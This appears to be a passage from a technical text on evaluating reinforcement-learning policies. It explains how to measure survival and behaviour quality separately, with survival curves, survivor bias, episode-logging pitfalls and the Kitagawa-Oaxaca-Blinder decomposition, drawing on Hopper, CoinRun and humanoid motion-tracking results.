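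Deaths matter here because an agent that ignores the coin will sometimes run into it by accident. Langosco and colleagues estimated how often this happens using a baseline in which the coin is invisible. Even agents trained only with the coin at the end of the level misgeneralized less often than this baseline. They may have learned to seek the coin to some extent, but *CoinRun* (2023), a follow-up paper named after the game, raises another possibility. Its standard agent collected the coin in 59.13% of test levels and its baseline agent in 55.50%. The paper acknowledges that this gap may exist only because the standard agent had learned to avoid monsters, lava and getting stuck.

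An outcome table for the test levels would help to settle this. It needs four classes: the agent died, got stuck, collected the coin, or reached the end without it. The last is easy to mistake for getting stuck, because under the original rules an agent waiting at the right-hand end stays there until the time limit, as does one stuck behind an obstacle. To tell the two apart, the evaluator has to log the furthest point the agent reached as well as how the episode ended. Logging whether the agent had already passed the coin when it died is also useful, because an agent that dies before reaching the coin gives no evidence about whether it would have taken it.

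### Endings that change during training

Some tasks need a longer list. Soenessardien, Przystupa and Luck (2026), in *Reference-Free Humanoid Skateboarding via Termination-Shaped Reinforcement Learning*, trained a simulated humanoid to ride a four-wheeled board by keeping one foot on it and pushing with the other. Episodes last up to 1,000 steps, or 20 seconds, but ten conditions end them early, including moving the foot on the board by more than 5 centimetres, twisting more than 0.4 radians away from the board, putting both feet on it, and tilting more than 50 degrees. Most of these conditions rule out some way of collecting reward without skating.

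Early in training, most terminations came from twisting or from the foot on the board slipping out of place. Both soon became rarer, while more episodes reached the time limit or ended with the board out of bounds. These causes show that the robot first learned to keep its stance and then began to travel, whereas average episode length would show only that it was lasting longer.

The plots give the number of terminations per training iteration rather than shares, so the counts depend on episode length. Each iteration collects 24 steps from each of 6,144 robots, or 147,456 steps. About 1,500 episodes end in each iteration if they average 100 steps, but only about 300 do if they average 500. If the average rose from 100 to 500 steps, the count for a cause responsible for a constant share of endings would fall by four fifths. Longer episodes account for some of the fall in foot displacements,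 but they cannot explain why out-of-bounds endings became more frequent.

Going out of bounds usually belongs with the falls, but in this task it needs its own class. The rule limits forward travel to 1.4 metres, and forward travel is what the reward encourages. The three training runs ended as follows:

| Run | Board speed (m/s) | Out-of-bounds endings per iteration | Mean length (steps) | Reward per episode | Reward per step |
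|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.359 | 5.83 | 480 | 306 | 0.64 |
| 1 | 0.185 | 2.63 | 583 | 352 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.267 | 4.83 | 433 | 281 | 0.65 |

The last column is the reward divided by the length. Run 1 was the slowest and earned the least per step, but it had the highest total because its episodes lasted longest. Someone choosing a policy by total reward would pick the slowest skater, partly because the faster ones went out of bounds more often, which ended their episodes early.

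### Recording errors

Even a well-designed log can be wrong if the software misreports how episodes end. Some code built on older interfaces still uses a single "done" signal for both termination and truncation. The rollout code of imitation, a library of imitation-learning algorithms, marks every finished trajectory as terminal, including those that hit a time limit. According to a comment in Stable-Baselines3's *Source code for stable_baselines3.common.evaluation*, a common wrapper (a layer of code around the environment) for Atari games can send "done" whenever the player loses a life, when the episode may not be over. The remedy is to put the Monitor wrapper, which records returns and lengths, directly around the environment, before any wrapper that changes rewards or endings.

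Automatic resets cause a different error. When software runs many environments in parallel, it usually restarts each one as soon as its episode ends. Towers (2025), in *Deep Dive*, describes three ways of doing this in Gymnasium. In "same-step" mode, the observation returned with the ending signal already belongs to the new episode, so an evaluator who checks it to find out why a hopper fell will see an upright robot. The true last observation is in a separate field, "final_obs" (called "final_observation" in older versions of Gymnasium and "terminal_observation" in Stable-Baselines3). Farama Foundation's *Vector*, an older documentation page, adds that the reset also overwrites the rest of the last step's information, including Hopper's reward components. In "next-step" mode, now the default, the last observation arrives normally and the next call performs the reset. Code that counts every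 call as a step will count one step too many for each later episode. The third mode leaves resets to the user.

Environments also differ in the reward they give on the step when the robot falls. *SafeExplorer* (Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues, 2026), a study of how to reduce falls during training, used three conventions. Ant, a four-legged robot, received the bonus on that step, the Go1 robot received zero, and a version of HalfCheetah that can fall received −1. The study counted falls separately and excluded time-limit endings from the count.

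In evaluation, the effect of paying or withholding that last bonus is

difference in mean return = survival bonus × share of episodes that end in a fall

This is at most 1 point in Hopper and 5 in the Humanoid task with a bonus of 5, which is negligible unless episodes are very short. It matters more in training, where the value target for the step on which the robot falls is that step's reward alone. The Farama Foundation reports faster learning since version 5 stopped giving the bonus on that step. The convention also allows a quick check of a Hopper version 5 log, where the total survival bonus should equal the number of steps in the episode if time ran out and be one less if the robot fell, as in the example above.

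### Stopping at the first N finished episodes

Parallel evaluation can also count too many short episodes. Suppose a policy lasts the full 1,000 steps in 80% of its episodes, earning 3,000 points in each, and falls at step 200 in the other 20%, earning 600. Its true mean return is 2,520. An evaluator runs 100 copies of the environment, restarts each one when its episode ends, and stops once 50 episodes have ended.

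At step 200, about 20 copies fall and start again. About 4 of those fall at step 400, and 1 more at step 600. No other episode finishes before step 1,000, when the 80 copies that never fell finish together and the evaluator takes the first 25. The sample then has 25 falls and 25 completed episodes. The measured completion rate is 50% instead of 80%, and the mean return is 1,800 instead of 2,520. With a target of 25 episodes, every episode in the sample would be a fall. Reward per step stays at 3, so the policy appears to have a much worse survival problem than it really has.

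One solution is to decide in advance how many episodes each copy will contribute. Stable-Baselines3 does this to remove bias, according to its documentation. The imitation library instead lets every unfinished episode run to its end once the target number of episodes is reached. In the example, this adds about 20 completed episodes to the 80 that finished at step 1,000. The sample then contains 100 completed episodes and 25 falls, which gives the correct completion rate of 80%. The library also shuffles the episodes, because short ones finish first and a user might keep only the beginning of the list.

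*Dungeons and Data* (2022) documents the bias in published results for NetHack, a dungeon game in which good players survive for a long time. Its training curves show a running average that includes each episode as soon as it finishes, so they over-represent short, low-scoring games. Its final evaluation instead assigns each parallel slot a set number of episodes, for a total of 1,024 per run. The paper attributes the gap between the curves and the final scores to this difference in method. In tasks where short episodes are successes, such as reaching a goal, the same mistake would make a policy look better than it is.

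### How many episodes to run

Counts of falls are noisy when falls are rare. The table gives 95% Wilson intervals for two observed completion rates. The Wilson interval is a standard range for a proportion and works reasonably well near 100%.

| Episodes | Observed rate 95% | Observed rate 98% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 88.8–97.8% | 93.0–99.4% |
| 200 | 91.0–97.3% | 95.0–99.2% |
| 500 | 92.7–96.6% | 96.4–98.9% |
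| 1,000 | 93.5–96.2% | 96.9–98.7% |
| 2,000 | 94.0–95.9% | 97.3–98.5% |

If one policy falls in 5 of 100 episodes and another in 2 of 100, the results are compatible with the same underlying rate. An evaluator needs nearly 600 episodes per policy for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between completion rates of 95% and 98% at the 5% significance level. Fifty episodes without a fall are compatible with a completion rate as low as 93%. With ten episodes, the default in Stable-Baselines3, that figure drops to 72%. These figures assume independent episodes. If the policy and the simulator are both deterministic, rerunning a seed repeats the same episode and adds no information.

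The intervals describe one trained policy. Training again with the same algorithm and a different seed can produce a policy that falls much more or less often. In *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2024) distinguish an agent, the product of one training run, from the algorithm that produces agents. Agents differ because their networks start with different random weights and then train on different data. Testing one agent for many episodes therefore provides little information about the algorithm, even though it provides a lot about that agent.

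In Cowling's results, four SmolVLA models trained on the same 200 demonstrations with different seeds started moving in 2, 3, 6 and 10 of their ten attempts, an overall starting rate of 52.5%. The standard error is about 8 percentage points if these are treated as 40 independent attempts, but about 18 points if they are treated as results from four models. The larger figure is the right one for a claim about the training method.

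For K training runs with n test episodes each,

variance of the average = (variance between runs) / K + (variance between episodes) / (K × n)

More episodes shrink only the second term. Suppose completion rates average 95% across runs, with a standard deviation of 5 points. Five runs of 100 episodes each give a standard error of 2.4 points. Ten times as many episodes per run reduce it only to 2.3, whereas spreading the original 500 episodes over ten runs reduces it to 1.8. *Is High Variance Unavoidable in RL?* (2021) found the same pattern in simulated control tasks, where using more than ten episodes for each of ten runs helped only slightly. In its walker task, 40 runs had a mean of 769 points and a standard deviation of 350. Changes that made training more stable raised the mean to 964 and cut the standard deviation to 6, probably in large part by preventing runs from failing badly.

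## Measuring survival and quality of behaviour separately

The simplest measure of survival is the completion rate, the share of episodes that reach their intended end (in Hopper, the time limit) without breaking a terminal constraint. It ignores timing, so a hopper that falls at step 990 counts the same as one that falls at step 20. Mean length up to the limit accounts for timing, but it counts each completed episode as 1,000 steps, even though the robot might have continued for much longer.

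An evaluator can also use these two numbers to work out how long the failed episodes lasted on average. *MimicAll* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) trained policies for humanoid motion tracking, in which a robot copies a recorded human movement, and tested them in trials of up to 30 seconds on 24 altered versions of one robot's body. A policy trained only on the standard body completed 54 of 192 trials and kept tracking for 14.74 seconds on average, so its 138 failures came after about 8.8 seconds on average. A policy trained on thousands of different bodies completed 180 trials and averaged 29.03 seconds, so its 12 failures came later, after about 14.5 seconds on average.

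### The survival curve and the hazard

An average cannot show whether failures cluster at a particular point in the episode. For that, an evaluator can plot the survival curve S(t), the share of episodes still running after step t. The hazard h(t) is the chance that an episode fails at step t given that it lasted until then:

h(t) = failures at step t / episodes still running when step t begins

To get past step t, an episode has to get through every earlier step as well, so

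S(t) = (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(t))

The completion rate is the height of this curve at the time limit. The mean episode length is the area under the curve, or S(0) + S(1) + … + S(999) for a 1,000-step limit, with S(0) = 1.

The table shows two invented Hopper policies, each run for 100 episodes. Hazards for single steps would be too noisy with so few episodes, so the steps are grouped into blocks of 200. On average, falls within a block happen halfway through it.

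| Steps | Policy A: falls | Policy A: hazard | Policy B: falls | Policy B: hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–200 | 20 of 100 | 20% | 0 of 100 | 0% |
| 201–400 | 0 of 80 | 0% | 5 of 100 | 5% |
| 401–600 | 0 of 80 | 0% | 10 of 95 | 11% |
| 601–800 | 0 of 80 | 0% | 20 of 85 | 24% |
| 801–1,000 | 0 of 80 | 0% | 35 of 65 | 54% |
| Completed | 80 | | 30 | |

Both policies last 820 steps on average. With policy A, a fifth of the robots fail at the start because they never settle into a gait, and the rest survive. With policy B, all the robots start well but begin to fail later, perhaps because each hop leaves them leaning a little further. A developer would work on policy A's first few hops and train policy B to correct small errors before they add up.

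The completion rates are 80% and 30%. With a limit of 200 steps they would have been 80% and 100%, which reverses the ranking. The two survival curves cross between steps 600 and 800.

A decreasing hazard is easy to misread. Policy A's hazard drops from 20% to zero, which could mean that every episode is risky at first. It could also mean that 20 of the starting states were bad and the other 80 robots were never in danger, in which case no robot became safer with time. Running each starting state several times with different random seeds would help distinguish these explanations, because bad starting states would keep producing falls.

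Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *MIMIC-MJX*, plotted a survival curve for a simulated rat. They trained it to copy 5-second clips of real rats, then had it follow complete three-hour recordings of 22 sessions from seven animals. Whenever the body strayed too far from the recorded pose, they ended the episode and started a new one from the recorded pose. About 83% of episodes were still running after two minutes.

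If the risk of failure was constant over time, about 0.16% of running episodes failed each second, and a test on 5-second clips would have shown 99% survival. But errors built up slowly, so the short test might have shown even higher survival. The restart rule also affects the curve, because an episode that follows a failure begins in the middle of the movement that caused it.

An episode that runs into the time limit has an unknown failure time, somewhere beyond the limit if there is one at all. Statisticians call such an observation censored. When all episodes share one limit, censoring causes little trouble, but batches with different limits need more care. Suppose an evaluator runs 50 episodes with a limit of 500 steps and 50 with a limit of 1,000. Five robots in each batch fall within the first 500 steps. Of the 45 that continue past that point, 9 fall before step 1,000. The Kaplan–Meier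 method, the standard one in medicine, divides the failures in each period by the episodes still under observation:

S(1,000) = (1 − 10/100) × (1 − 9/45) = 0.72

Counting the 45 censored episodes as survivors would give 81%, and leaving them out would give 65%.

The method assumes that whatever stopped the observation was unrelated to how the robot was doing. This holds when the observation ends at a preset limit, but not when a technician catches a real robot as it starts to tip.

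### Behaviour in the steps a policy gets

A measure of behaviour should not increase just because the episode lasted longer. Reward per step is the most general choice, but in Hopper it includes the survival bonus. Hoppers moving at 1 and 2 metres per second earn about 2 and 3 points a step, so the faster one scores only 50% higher despite being twice as fast. Subtracting the bonus removes this distortion.

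Averages per step can still depend on episode length. Suppose two hoppers pick up speed in the same way, averaging 1 metre per second over the first 100 steps and 2 metres per second from then on. One falls at step 200 and the other completes all 1,000 steps. Without the bonus, and ignoring the small control cost, the first averages 1.5 points a step and the second 1.9, because the slow start takes up half of the short episode and a tenth of the long one. If the evaluator compares them over the same time steps, such as 101 to 200, both average 2 points a step.

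In other tasks, short episodes have the advantage. A robot following a recorded movement tends to drift from the intended path, so an episode that ends early has less time to build up error. Li, Xu and colleagues calculated error only up to the first failure. On one set of movements, the design with the lowest position error averaged 661 millimetres and lasted 20.7 of 30 seconds, while the longest-lasting design averaged 907 millimetres and lasted 21.9 seconds. If error grows in proportion to time, a run that is 5% shorter should have an average error about 5% lower. The reported error was 27% lower, so the shorter duration probably explains only a small part of the difference. Li, Xu and colleagues conclude that completion and global accuracy favour different designs.

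*MimicX* (2026), which trains humanoids to copy movements from video, gives no full-length tracking error for a group of runs if any of them fails, and reports only the group's completion rate. It separately compares runs over an earlier stretch of the movement, and checks that enough of them reached that far.

Task measures such as speed, energy use or tracking error often mean more to a user than reward does, but some of them also depend on survival. Guo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Selection of Online Algorithms with Simulator Ensembles*, trained Hopper policies on rewards with different weights, so they needed a score that did not depend on the weights. Their episodes last at most 250 steps, or two seconds. An episode scores 0 if its average squared effort exceeds a bound. Otherwise the score rises from 0 at 1.52 metres travelled to 1 at 3.05 metres.

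Effort is an average over the steps that the episode lasted, so a fall does not automatically lower it. Distance also depends on how long the robot stays up, because it is speed multiplied by time. A hopper averaging 2.3 metres per second passes 3.05 metres at about step 166 and gets full marks even if it then falls. One averaging 1.6 metres per second has to stay up until step 238. Distance is a reasonable score for a user who wants the robot to get somewhere, but speed is a better measure of how well it moves.

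### Survivor bias

Many evaluators calculate speed or error only for completed episodes, reasoning that a fallen robot has no gait to measure. This can make the worse policy look better. Suppose 60 of 100 starting states are easy, with the robot upright and still, and 40 are hard, with the robot already tipping.

| | Easy starts (60) | Hard starts (40) | All finished episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy C | 60 finish, 2.0 m/s | 36 finish, 1.0 m/s | 96 finish, 1.63 m/s |
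| Policy D | 57 finish, 1.8 m/s | 4 finish, 0.8 m/s | 61 finish, 1.73 m/s |

Policy D is slower than policy C from both easy and hard starts, and it falls far more often overall. But its average speed over finished episodes is higher, because nearly all the episodes it finished had easy starts. Policy C's average includes 36 episodes in which it recovered slowly from a hard start, and policy D fell in most episodes of that kind.

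Real failures are just as uneven. Luo, Yuan and colleagues (2025) trained SONIC, a general motion tracker for a humanoid robot, and compared it with OpenHomie, a walking controller, at commanded speeds of up to 5 metres per second. SONIC stayed upright in 197 of 200 runs and OpenHomie in 86. OpenHomie's survival rate fell below 20% at speeds above roughly 2.5 metres per second, so an average over its surviving runs would mostly reflect slow walking.

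SONIC also fails on some kinds of movement. *SuperMimic* (2026) tested the released version of SONIC on 129,514 recorded movements, and SONIC failed all 44 flips, all 22 side rolls and 15 of the 24 broad jumps. Any average over the movements SONIC finished therefore excludes flips and side rolls. Excluding the failed movements barely changes an average over so many, but it would have a much larger effect on a test set of acrobatics.

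### Truncation by death

Medical statisticians call this problem truncation by death. Suppose a trial measures patients' memory a year after treatment, and some patients die before then. If the new drug keeps very ill patients alive, the average score among survivors may fall, and the drug will seem to harm memory. The patients who died never had a score to record, unlike patients whose forms were lost. Likewise, a hopper that fell at step 400 has no gait to measure at step 800.

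One remedy is to compare treatments only among the patients who would survive under either one. The average difference in outcome within this group is called the survivor average causal effect. Each patient in a trial receives only one treatment, so researchers cannot tell exactly who belongs to the group and have to estimate the effect using assumptions they cannot fully check.

Suppose that invented policy C finishes from every start that invented policy D does. From those 61 starts, policy C averages 1.93 metres per second and policy D 1.73, which restores the right order. The result applies only to those starts, almost all of which are easy. If policy D fell from nearly every start, very few would be left for the comparison. Adding a third policy can change the result for the first two, because the comparison then includes only the starts that all three survive.

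The other remedy keeps every patient and ranks death below any outcome among survivors. Under the same rule, policy C wins 61 of the 100 starts because both policies finish and C is faster, and another 35 because only C finishes. Neither policy finishes the last 4, which count as ties unless the evaluator ranks a later fall above an earlier one. Reporting 61 and 35 separately is better than reporting 96 wins, since the total does not show how much of the advantage comes from speed.

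This ranking reflects a value judgement that avoiding a fall matters more than running well. A hopper that stands still for 1,000 steps beats one that runs well and falls at step 999. Among the policies trained on the Hopper recordings, the ranking would put the one that went nowhere ahead of the behaviour-cloned one in every episode that the behaviour-cloned policy failed to complete. That order suits a user for whom any fall is a disaster, but it would be hard to defend for a simulated runner.

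### Running both policies from the same start

In a simulator, an evaluator can run both policies from the same starting state with the same random seed and see from the log which starts both survive. A medical trial cannot give the same patient both treatments in this way. Guo and colleagues point out that MuJoCo, the physics engine behind Hopper, is deterministic. If the policies are also deterministic and nothing else adds noise, the evaluator does not have to estimate what would have happened under the other policy.

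Pairing also makes differences easier to detect. For outcomes X and Y of two policies,

variance of (X − Y) = variance of X + variance of Y − 2 × covariance of X and Y

When difficult starting states lower both policies' scores, the covariance is positive and the difference between the scores varies less than it would between unrelated episodes. In their main Hopper experiment, Guo and colleagues tested two rules for choosing reward weights on the same 300 simulated datasets. With the smallest datasets, the rules had mean scores of 0.956 and 0.933, with standard errors of 0.005 and 0.007. These means are about 2.7 standard errors apart if the results are treated as independent, while the paired test gave 3.8.

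Li, Xu and colleagues used pairing to test whether a policy used the description of the robot's body it received as input. They changed only the description, keeping the policy, body, movement and simulator the same. The policy completed 61.7% of 30-second trials with the right description and 47.0% with another robot's description, a difference of 14.6 points (95% interval 13.6 to 15.7). They calculated the interval by treating each of the 464 bodies as a unit, because the 24 trials on each body are not independent.

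Randomness weakens the match even when both policies run with the same seed. The seed fixes the sequence of random numbers, but the policies may use them differently. Once their actions differ, the same random push can hit one hopper in mid-air and the other as it lands. If one episode draws an extra number, every later draw shifts by one place and the two runs no longer share the same noise.

Tying each random number to its place in the run, as with parallel environments, prevents this shift. Guo and colleagues did this in a simpler set of simulations, in which an algorithm repeatedly chooses between two options with noisy payoffs. They drew one noise value in advance for every combination of round, option and repetition.

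Even when the noise is perfectly aligned between the two policies, a start that both survive with one seed may end in a fall with another, so each policy only has some probability of surviving a given start. The evaluator can run each policy many times from each start and compare behaviour on the starts where both nearly always survive, but this takes a lot of episodes.

### What humanoid researchers report

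In 2018, Peng and colleagues summarised each skill by a single normalised return. Their front flip averaged 0.485 over 32 episodes, which could mean falls in about half the attempts or mediocre imitation in all of them.

Papers from 2025 and 2026 usually report both a success rate and a tracking error. The error is typically the average distance between the robot's body parts and where the recorded movement would put them, often measured relative to the robot's pelvis so that drift across the floor does not count. In Luo and colleagues' main comparison, a movement fails if the height of the robot's pelvis, a hand or a foot is off by more than 0.25 metres. On kinds of movement absent from SONIC's training data, SONIC succeeded 98.5% of the time with an average error of 23.7 millimetres, while an earlier tracker, BeyondMimic, succeeded 82.0% of the time with an average error of 40.9 millimetres.

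These errors cover successful movements only. BeyondMimic's average therefore leaves out more of the test set, probably the harder part, and SONIC still has the lower error. Survivor bias most likely makes SONIC's lead in accuracy look smaller than it is. (The two trackers learned from different data, so the comparison does not show which training method is better.)

The definition of failure varies a good deal between papers:

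- *Track Any Motions under Any Disturbances* (2025) fails a movement when average joint position error or root height error exceeds 0.2 metres.
- *Ada-BFM* (2026) allows an average body error of up to 0.5 metres in world coordinates, and also plots how the success rate changes with the threshold.
- Li, Xu and colleagues allow 0.8 metres or 1.6 radians, and count a failure only if the error lasts for five steps in a row, or a tenth of a second. They record falls separately, since a robot can lose the movement without falling over.
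- *Towards Adaptable Humanoid Control via Adaptive Motion Tracking* (2025) allows a full metre, checked only at selected keyframes.

In *SONIC-K1*, Kolesnichenko, Cardenas and Kim (2026) show how much the definition matters. They adapted SONIC to a smaller robot and scored the same policy under three rules. The first is SONIC's own. The "no-fall" rule checks only that the root stays within 0.25 metres of the right height and 1 radian of the right orientation. The "official" rule, from SONIC's published code, also requires each foot to stay within 0.2 metres of its correct position in world coordinates.

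| Test movements | SONIC rule | No-fall rule | Official rule | Error (mm) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out clips | 97.4% | 98.4% | 91.9% | 15.4 |
| PHUMA | 93.6% | 97.3% | 85.0% | 22.4 |
| 100STYLE | 99.0% | 98.5% | 77.0% | 22.5 |
| LAFAN1, 10-second windows | 70.6% | 75.5% | 45.0% | 31.9 |
| LAFAN1, full clips | 18.5% | 27.7% | 0.0% | 28.1 |

On 100STYLE, a collection of walks and runs in different styles, the robot rarely falls, but its feet often end up in the wrong place. The same policy is therefore almost perfect if only falls count as failures, but fails nearly a quarter of the time if misplaced feet also count.

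The two LAFAN1 rows show survivor bias. Full clips are much harder than 10-second windows, and success drops from 70.6% to 18.5%, yet the error improves from 31.9 to 28.1 millimetres. The second error figure covers only the 12 of 65 full clips that succeeded, presumably the easiest ones. The rows also show that failures cluster in certain clips. Each clip yields about 21 windows, and if every window had the same independent 70.6% chance of success, fewer than one full clip in a thousand would succeed. This clustering fits the paper's remark that LAFAN1 includes falling and getting up, movements outside the training data.

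Other papers average the error over every frame before failure. *Retargeting Matters* (2025) does this for all frames in which the policy is "alive". *Holosoma-Tracker* (Cao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) does the same on one of its two benchmarks, where a run fails once the pelvis is 0.30 metres too high or too low. This method keeps some data from failed runs, but if a robot falls just before a jump, the average leaves out the jump. *Holosoma-Tracker* therefore always reports errors together with success or the fraction of the clip completed.

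Results on *HumanTracker* (2026), a benchmark that sorts movements into four families, show why survival and accuracy should be measured separately. The paper's comparison on 2,500 test clips includes its main tracker and one trained using far fewer resources. In the "highly dynamic" family, the second tracker had the lower joint error, 0.061 radians against 0.082, but completed only 55.6% of clips against 84.7%. A third tracker, Humanoid-GPT, did better than both, with an error of 0.047 radians and 87.3% of clips completed, so higher accuracy does not have to mean lower survival.

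In a few papers, the robot continues after a failure. *HIGenNTO* (2026) records each termination but plays every movement to the end, because otherwise a policy that fails early would be scored mostly on the easy opening. *Gated Residual Body-Hand Coordination for Whole-Body Humanoid Teleoperation* (2026) measures success in runs that can terminate early, and tracking error in separate runs that always continue to the end. Each policy's averages then cover the same frames, although the robot may be lying on the floor in some of them.

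Where only averages over successful clips are available, a rough calculation can show whether survivor bias might change the conclusion. Kolesnichenko and colleagues retrained their policy to cope with the torque limits and delays of the real robot. With a simulated delay of 40 milliseconds, success on PHUMA rose from 78.0% to 91.7%, but the error also rose, from 23.9 to 25.4 millimetres. Suppose the new policy completes every clip that the old one did and is exactly as accurate on them. Its error on the additional clips would then have to be

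(91.7 × 25.4 − 78.0 × 23.9) / (91.7 − 78.0) ≈ 34 mm

That error is plausible for clips that the old policy could not finish, and it is close to the 31.9 millimetres on the LAFAN1 windows. The harder clips could therefore explain the whole increase. But the retraining probably also reduced accuracy somewhat, since without the delay the two policies have similar success rates and the new one's error is still 2.6 millimetres higher. Averaging the error over the clips that both policies complete would show how much the retraining reduced accuracy, and Kolesnichenko and colleagues could calculate this from runs they have already done.

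## Splitting a difference in return into two parts

Suppose one Hopper policy scores 2,100 points less than another, and its robot falls earlier and moves more slowly. An evaluator can use simple algebra to divide the 2,100 points between the earlier fall and the slower movement.

Let S(t) be the probability that an episode reaches step t. (This is the survival curve from the previous section moved along by one step, because an episode reaches step t if it is still running after step t − 1.) Let m(t) be the mean reward at step t among the episodes that reach it. Episodes that have already ended add nothing at step t, so the average over all episodes is S(t) × m(t), and

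mean return = S(1) × m(1) + S(2) × m(2) + … + S(1,000) × m(1,000)

For two policies A and B, the difference at any one step is

S_A × m_A − S_B × m_B = (S_A − S_B) × (m_A + m_B)/2 + (m_A − m_B) × (S_A + S_B)/2

Multiplying out the right-hand side confirms this, because the mixed products S_A × m_B and S_B × m_A cancel. Adding up all the steps gives

survival part = Σ (S_A(t) − S_B(t)) × average of m_A(t) and m_B(t)

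behaviour part = Σ (m_A(t) − m_B(t)) × average of S_A(t) and S_B(t)

The two parts always add up to the difference in mean return. In HalfCheetah, every episode runs to the last step, so the survival part is zero.

### A method from demography

The demographer Evelyn Kitagawa published this formula in 1955 in "Components of a Difference between Two Rates". A town can have a higher death rate than its neighbour because its people are older or because people of the same age die more often. To separate these effects, Kitagawa multiplied the difference in each age group's share of the population by the average of the two towns' death rates for that group, and the difference in death rates by the average share. Here, S(t) replaces the population shares and m(t) replaces the death rates.

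In 1973 the economists Ronald Oaxaca and Alan Blinder separately published a version that uses linear regression to split a wage gap into two parts. One part comes from differences in workers' characteristics, such as schooling, and the other from differences in the wages associated with those characteristics. Neither knew of Kitagawa's paper. Oaxaca and Sierminska (2025), in *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa*, show that Kitagawa's method is a special case of the regression method, with a yes-or-no outcome and categorical characteristics. Many recent papers call the method the "Kitagawa-Oaxaca-Blinder decomposition".

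The calculation below compares two invented Hopper policies in blocks of 200 steps. The share of episodes still running is the average of S(t) over the block, and the reward per step is the total reward collected in the block divided by the number of steps taken in it.

| Steps | E: share running | E: reward per step | F: share running | F: reward per step | Survival part | Behaviour part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
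| 1–200 | 1.00 | 2.5 | 1.00 | 2.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 201–400 | 0.95 | 3.2 | 0.80 | 3.0 | 93 | 35 |
| 401–600 | 0.90 | 3.2 | 0.60 | 2.8 | 180 | 60 |
| 601–800 | 0.90 | 3.2 | 0.50 | 2.6 | 232 | 84 |
| 801–1,000 | 0.90 | 3.2 | 0.40 | 2.6 | 290 | 78 |
| Total | | | | | 795 | 257 |

Policy E's mean return is 2,836 and policy F's is 1,784. About three quarters of this 1,052-point gap comes from survival. The policies are identical in the rows for the first 200 steps. Policy F then begins both to slow down and to fall, so a developer could start by looking at what happens to its gait around that point.

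### The split for the four Hopper policies

Published results rarely include rewards for each step, but mean length and mean return are enough for a simpler version. With L for mean length and r for reward per step,

survival part = (L_A − L_B) × (r_A + r_B)/2

behaviour part = (r_A − r_B) × (L_A + L_B)/2

For policies E and F this gives 777 and 275 points, close to the figures from the table. They differ slightly because a hopper earns less while getting up to speed. Policy F has shorter episodes, so the slow start makes up a larger share of its running time and lowers its reward per step, which the simpler version counts as worse behaviour.

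The next table applies this split to the four policies from Li and colleagues' experiments. Policy A is ATAC's policy, the best of the four.

| Policy | Points behind ATAC | Survival part | Behaviour part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 1,569 | 1,483 | 86 |
| CQL, random reward | 2,102 | 1,637 | 465 |
| PSPI, negated reward | 2,294 | 0 | 2,294 |

Falling accounts for almost all of the return lost by the behaviour cloning policy and more than three quarters of the return lost by CQL's policy, which loses the rest by moving more slowly. PSPI's policy loses all of its return by not moving forward.

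### Averages that hide two groups

These figures are averages over ten training runs, and every run may be far from the average. When Li and colleagues deleted the recorded falls from the random Hopper data but kept the true reward, ATAC's policies lasted 567 steps on average, with a standard error of 145. That is close to the largest standard error possible for ten runs with this mean. Five runs that lasted all 1,000 steps and five that fell after about 134 would produce the same average and almost the same standard error.

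Suppose five of an invented algorithm's ten training runs produce policies as good as ATAC's best, and the other five produce policies that earn 1 point a step and fall at step 20. The runs average 510 steps and 1,652 points, and the difference from ATAC splits into 1,598 points for survival and 34 for behaviour. This split looks much like that of behaviour cloning, whose ten runs all had similar average lengths. Behaviour cloning needs a steadier gait, whereas the invented algorithm already produces an excellent gait in half its runs and needs more reliable training. Plotting each run's mean length against its reward per step would show the difference.

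### Other weights give other answers

The formula averages the two policies' rewards and the two policies' lengths, but other weights also make the parts add up. The survival part can use policy A's reward per step, as long as the behaviour part uses policy B's length, or the other way round. A third option uses policy B's figures for both and reports the remainder as an interaction. Kitagawa also described a version with an interaction term. For CQL's policy against ATAC's, the results are:

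| Weights | Survival part | Behaviour part | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averages of both policies | 1,637 | 465 | none |
| ATAC's reward, CQL's length | 1,815 | 288 | none |
| CQL's reward, ATAC's length | 1,459 | 643 | none |
| CQL's reward, CQL's length | 1,459 | 288 | 355 |

The second row adds up to one point too many because of rounding. Survival's share of the gap ranges from 69% to 86% in the first three rows. In the last row, CQL's robot would gain 1,459 points if it stopped falling but moved no better, and 288 if it moved as well as ATAC's but fell just as early. The other 355 points require both improvements, because they come from moving faster during the extra steps.

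The averages treat both policies alike, so swapping A and B only changes the signs, but they work badly for very short episodes. For example, one of the invented runs that fell at step 20 earned 2.28 points a step less than ATAC's policy, so it lost 46 points through poor movement. The averaged formula puts the behaviour part at 1,164 because it applies the difference in reward per step to 510 steps, most of which the robot never took. Using ATAC's reward per step and the run's own length gives 3,217 for survival and 46 for behaviour, which describes such an early fall much better.

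Logarithms avoid the choice of weights. In a later chapter on the wage gap between men and women, Oaxaca treats the wage ratio as a productivity ratio multiplied by a discrimination factor, and takes logarithms to turn the product into a sum. Return is also a product, so

log(return of A / return of B) = log(L_A / L_B) + log(r_A / r_B)

CQL's policy has episodes 44.7% as long as ATAC's and earns 80.4% as much reward per step, so its return is 36% of ATAC's. On the log scale, the shorter episodes account for 79% of the difference in return. This split works only when rewards per step are positive on average, and it does not extend to the version that sums S(t) × m(t) over many steps.

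Some evaluators will want to split the difference into more than two parts. The Census Bureau's 1993 manual, *Standardization and Decomposition of Rates*, covers rates that are the product of several factors. Distance travelled, for example, is steps survived × hops per step × metres per hop, so an evaluator could calculate how much of a slow hopper's lost distance comes from infrequent hops and how much from short ones.

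### Steps that only one policy reaches

The step-by-step version is undefined at any step t that no episode of policy B reaches. S_B(t) is then zero, and m_B(t) does not exist because there are no rewards to average.

Suppose two hoppers both earn 2 points a step for the first 100 steps and 3 points a step after that, but one always falls at step 200 and the other completes all 1,000. Their returns are 500 and 2,900. They behave identically while both are up, so the sensible split attributes 2,400 points to survival and none to behaviour. The evaluator gets this result by using the longer-lasting policy's m(t) at steps where the other has none. The length-and-rate version, with averaged weights, attributes 2,160 points to survival and 240 to behaviour.

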